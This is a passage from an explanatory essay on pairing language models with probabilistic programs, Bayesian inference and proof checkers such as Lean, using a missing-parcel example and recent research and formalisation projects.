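Hoveyda and colleagues tested this on 1,727 searches. When the models also had a description of each candidate, OrLog put correct answers at the top more often than language models that judged the whole request at once, especially for requests containing "or". It also used about 90 per cent fewer tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The models were from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral families, so the accuracy gain might be smaller with current models.

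A weakness of this design is that the separate probabilities of A and B don't determine the probability of "A or B", just as they don't determine that of "A and B". ProbLog calculates it by assuming that the statements are independent. Suppose a museum is known to be in either Paris or Amsterdam, but not which, and a model scores each city at 0.5. ProbLog then gives "Paris or Amsterdam" a probability of 0.75, when it should be 1.

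The list of candidates was a larger limit. For 746 of the 1,727 searches, even the better of the two search engines returned no correct answer among its 20 candidates, so reasoning about those candidates could not help.

### Programs that simulate the situation

A probabilistic program is a computer program that makes random choices. To model the parcel, we write a few lines that choose its location with the probabilities in the first table and then decide whether there is a card. We run the program 10,000 times and throw away every run that does not match what the owner saw. About 600 runs remain. In about 300 of them the parcel is in the van, in 200 it is stolen, and in 100 a neighbour has it. These proportions match the posteriors we calculated before, and we did not need a formula to get them. Programs can also contain loops and functions, so the same lines could model a van with 200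 parcels.

*From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to translate English into such programs. In the main example, a person describes a tug-of-war tournament. The researchers wrote the basic program by hand, giving each player a strength, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 50, and a tendency to be lazy. The language model turned "Josh won against Lio" into a condition that a run of the program must meet to be kept, and turned questions into quantities to compute.

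Given that Josh had beaten Lio, Alex and then both together, the system gave a newcomer, Gabe, a 24 per cent chance of beating him. When Gabe did win, the system treated this as good evidence that Gabe was strong if it had information that Josh was rarely lazy, and as weak evidence if it had information that he was often lazy.

The translation still involves invented numbers. The language model translated "pretty strong" as a strength above 60 and "real slackers" as a laziness above 0.9. Wong and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, though sensible. They illustrate the idea with examples but do not measure how often the translation goes wrong.

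### Building the model on demand

The tug-of-war program has no place for an injured shoulder. A person who hears about one simply takes it into account, and doing the same by machine requires finding the relevant facts among everything it knows, which is the difficulty that Bar-Hillel raised in 1958. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, proposed building a new, small model for each question. A language model does the building:

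1. It translates the observations and questions into code, leaving blanks for anything not yet defined.
2. It describes in English what else matters, such as that a pulled muscle weakens an athlete in later matches, and lists which factors depend on which.
3. It produces eight versions of this description and scores them, and the best one goes forward.
4. It writes a full probabilistic program from that description.
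5. An ordinary inference program runs the result and answers the questions.

In three experiments, people and the system were given stories about athletes, then judged the athletes' strength and effort and predicted the outcomes of new matches. The stories explained how the relevant factors worked in one experiment (78 participants) and only named them in another (80 participants). In the last experiment, 20 participants made these judgments from stories to which other volunteers had added details, such as an energy drink.

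The system's average answers generally matched people's about as well as one half of the participants matched the other half. The same language model, Llama 3.1 70B, did worse when it answered without a program, even if it wrote out its reasoning. The gap was largest with the volunteers' details. The researchers suspect, from a qualitative look at the answers, that the language model gave too much weight to surprises, such as a strong athlete's single defeat.

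The experiment with added details was only partly open-ended. Volunteers wrote 81 comments, but the researchers kept only nine, each about a single athlete. The system also failed to handle sentences like the one about the pulled muscle until the researchers supplied code for "before" and "after". A coherent program can also be wrong. The language model made up the figures in two programs, one that multiplied an athlete's pulling strength by 1.3 after an energy drink and another that multiplied it by 0.7 after a shoulder injury. The only automatic test of a finished program was whether it ran.

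Still, this improves on the hand-built models of the 1990s and 2000s, because no one had to anticipate the energy drink. A language model's selection of relevant factors is fallible, but it gives the designer a starting point that neither logic nor probability provides.

*Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method to produce training material. Language models wrote nearly 15,000 scenarios and a program for each, and the researchers trained small models on the programs' answers. On sports stories, the R² between Llama 3 8B's answers and people's rose from 0.509 to 0.775 (1 would be perfect), about the same as the 2025 system's 0.769.

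The training also improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the average gap between the two fell from 28 to 11 percentage points, while accuracy rose only from 60.0 to 61.2 per cent. So the model mostly learned how confident to be, and it learned this better from the full range of probabilities than from a single best estimate.

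Zhang and colleagues also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro made larger errors on the scenarios than even the untrained Llama. But they measured error as distance from the generated program's answer, so a model that made different, equally reasonable assumptions about the athletes would score badly too. The trained model also answers without producing a program, so a user can no longer look up the assumption about energy drinks and dispute it.

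Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, used a language model to propose explanations and Bayes' theorem to weigh them. Each explanation is an English sentence with matching code, and shorter sentences get higher priors. In one test, the task was to work out a hidden rule for transforming lists of numbers. With five proposals at a time, the system was better at predicting which of 250 rules people would find hard than an earlier program that searched through as many as 500,000 candidates.

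The system also reproduced the effect of order on human judgments. People who see the numbers 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36, 39 in that order tend to think the category is "numbers around 30". If 31 comes near the end instead, they settle on multiples of three. Bayes' theorem gives the same posterior in either order because it multiplies the same likelihoods. The system is sensitive to order because it keeps only a few explanations and may have dropped the right one early. This makes it a better model of people but worse at identifying the category, so a designer has to decide which of these matters.

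The same system can choose its next question by expected information gain, the measure that Oaksford and Chater applied to Wason's cards. For the missing parcel, asking the driver to check the van has an expected gain of 1 bit on the first day, and asking the neighbours has 0.65, so the owner should ring the courier first. In a simulated shopping task, questions chosen this way found the customer's preferred product more often than questions from a language model alone. Piriyakulkij and colleagues avoided reasoning models because they wanted many plausible explanations, and developers train reasoning models to give one best answer.

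### Where the premises are exact

None of this machinery is needed to find out whether a theorem follows from the axioms of mathematics. There, logic has had its greatest success, with the help of programs called proof checkers. A proof checker such as Lean reads a theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program at its centre, the kernel, contains a short list of rules and tests every step against them. In outline, a tiny proof might look like this:

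1. If a whole number n is even, then n² is even (already proved).
2. 6 is even (already proved).
3. 6² is even (from lines 1 and 2, by modus ponens).

The kernel puts 6 in place of n in line 1, compares the "if" part with line 2 symbol by symbol, and accepts line 3. If someone swapped lines 2 and 3, it would reject the proof, although every line would still be true, because affirming the consequent is not one of its rules. The check is the same whoever wrote the proof, so a language model can generate the steps and the kernel will reject any that are invalid.

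In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher. In October, Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, took 24 days and found mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

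A proof like this is hard to trust without a checker because it is so long. If each page had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a mistake, the chance of 15,000 pages without a mistake would be about one in three million. Everyday arguments lose certainty in the same way as their premises accumulate, but a checked proof has only axioms as premises and each step is practically certain, so even a million steps add almost no doubt.

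The remaining doubt is whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Suppose someone formalising Fermat's Last Theorem wants to add the condition a < c, which is harmless because any solution would have to satisfy it, but types c < a by mistake. The theorem is now trivial, because aⁿ alone is larger than cⁿ, and the kernel would correctly accept a two-line proof.

Readers can check that a formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem matches what mathematicians meant, because it fits on one line. The classification of finite simple groups leaves far more to check, because its statement relies on definitions of 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones. Outside mathematics, the gap between the formal statement and the intended meaning is wider still. A checker could prove that a courier's software always refunds a customer when delivery fails, but someone must first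 decide whether leaving a parcel behind the bins counts as delivery.

### How to choose

The most important consideration is how certain the premises are. Tax rules, timetables and computer programs have premises that are exact, or that people have agreed to treat as exact, so attaching probabilities to them only adds a source of error. When the premises are only likely, the system needs to track how doubt builds up over a long chain of steps.

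The cost of a mistake determines how much certainty is enough. Peharz defines the best decision as the one with the lowest expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose an unnecessary replacement costs the owner $20, and waiting another day costs $5 if the parcel is stolen. Ordering a replacement is then the better choice only if the probability of theft is above 0.8, so the owner should wait even on the second morning. If the parcel contains medicine and the delay would cost $60, the threshold falls to 0.25, and the owner should order at once. The rule base cannot make this distinction because it cannot represent a theft that is one-third likely.

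If someone may later have to justify the decision, the system should leave a record that others can check. A formal proof is the best such record, followed by a list of the rules a program applied. A Bayesian network or probabilistic program shows its numbers, so a critic can at least object to the 1.3 for the energy drink. A language model's written reasoning is weaker evidence of how it reached an answer. Hoveyda and colleagues cite research showing that such reasoning can hide inconsistencies or rationalise a wrong answer.

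The designer should also ask whether anyone can list the relevant facts in advance. This is possible for a chess program or a refund deadline, but not for a missing parcel. For the parcel, a language model is worth having despite its poor judgement, as long as something else weighs the explanations it proposes. A sensible assistant might take the probabilities of those explanations from the courier's records where these exist, and reserve some probability for causes that nobody has thought of. It could handle the refund deadline with an ordinary rule.
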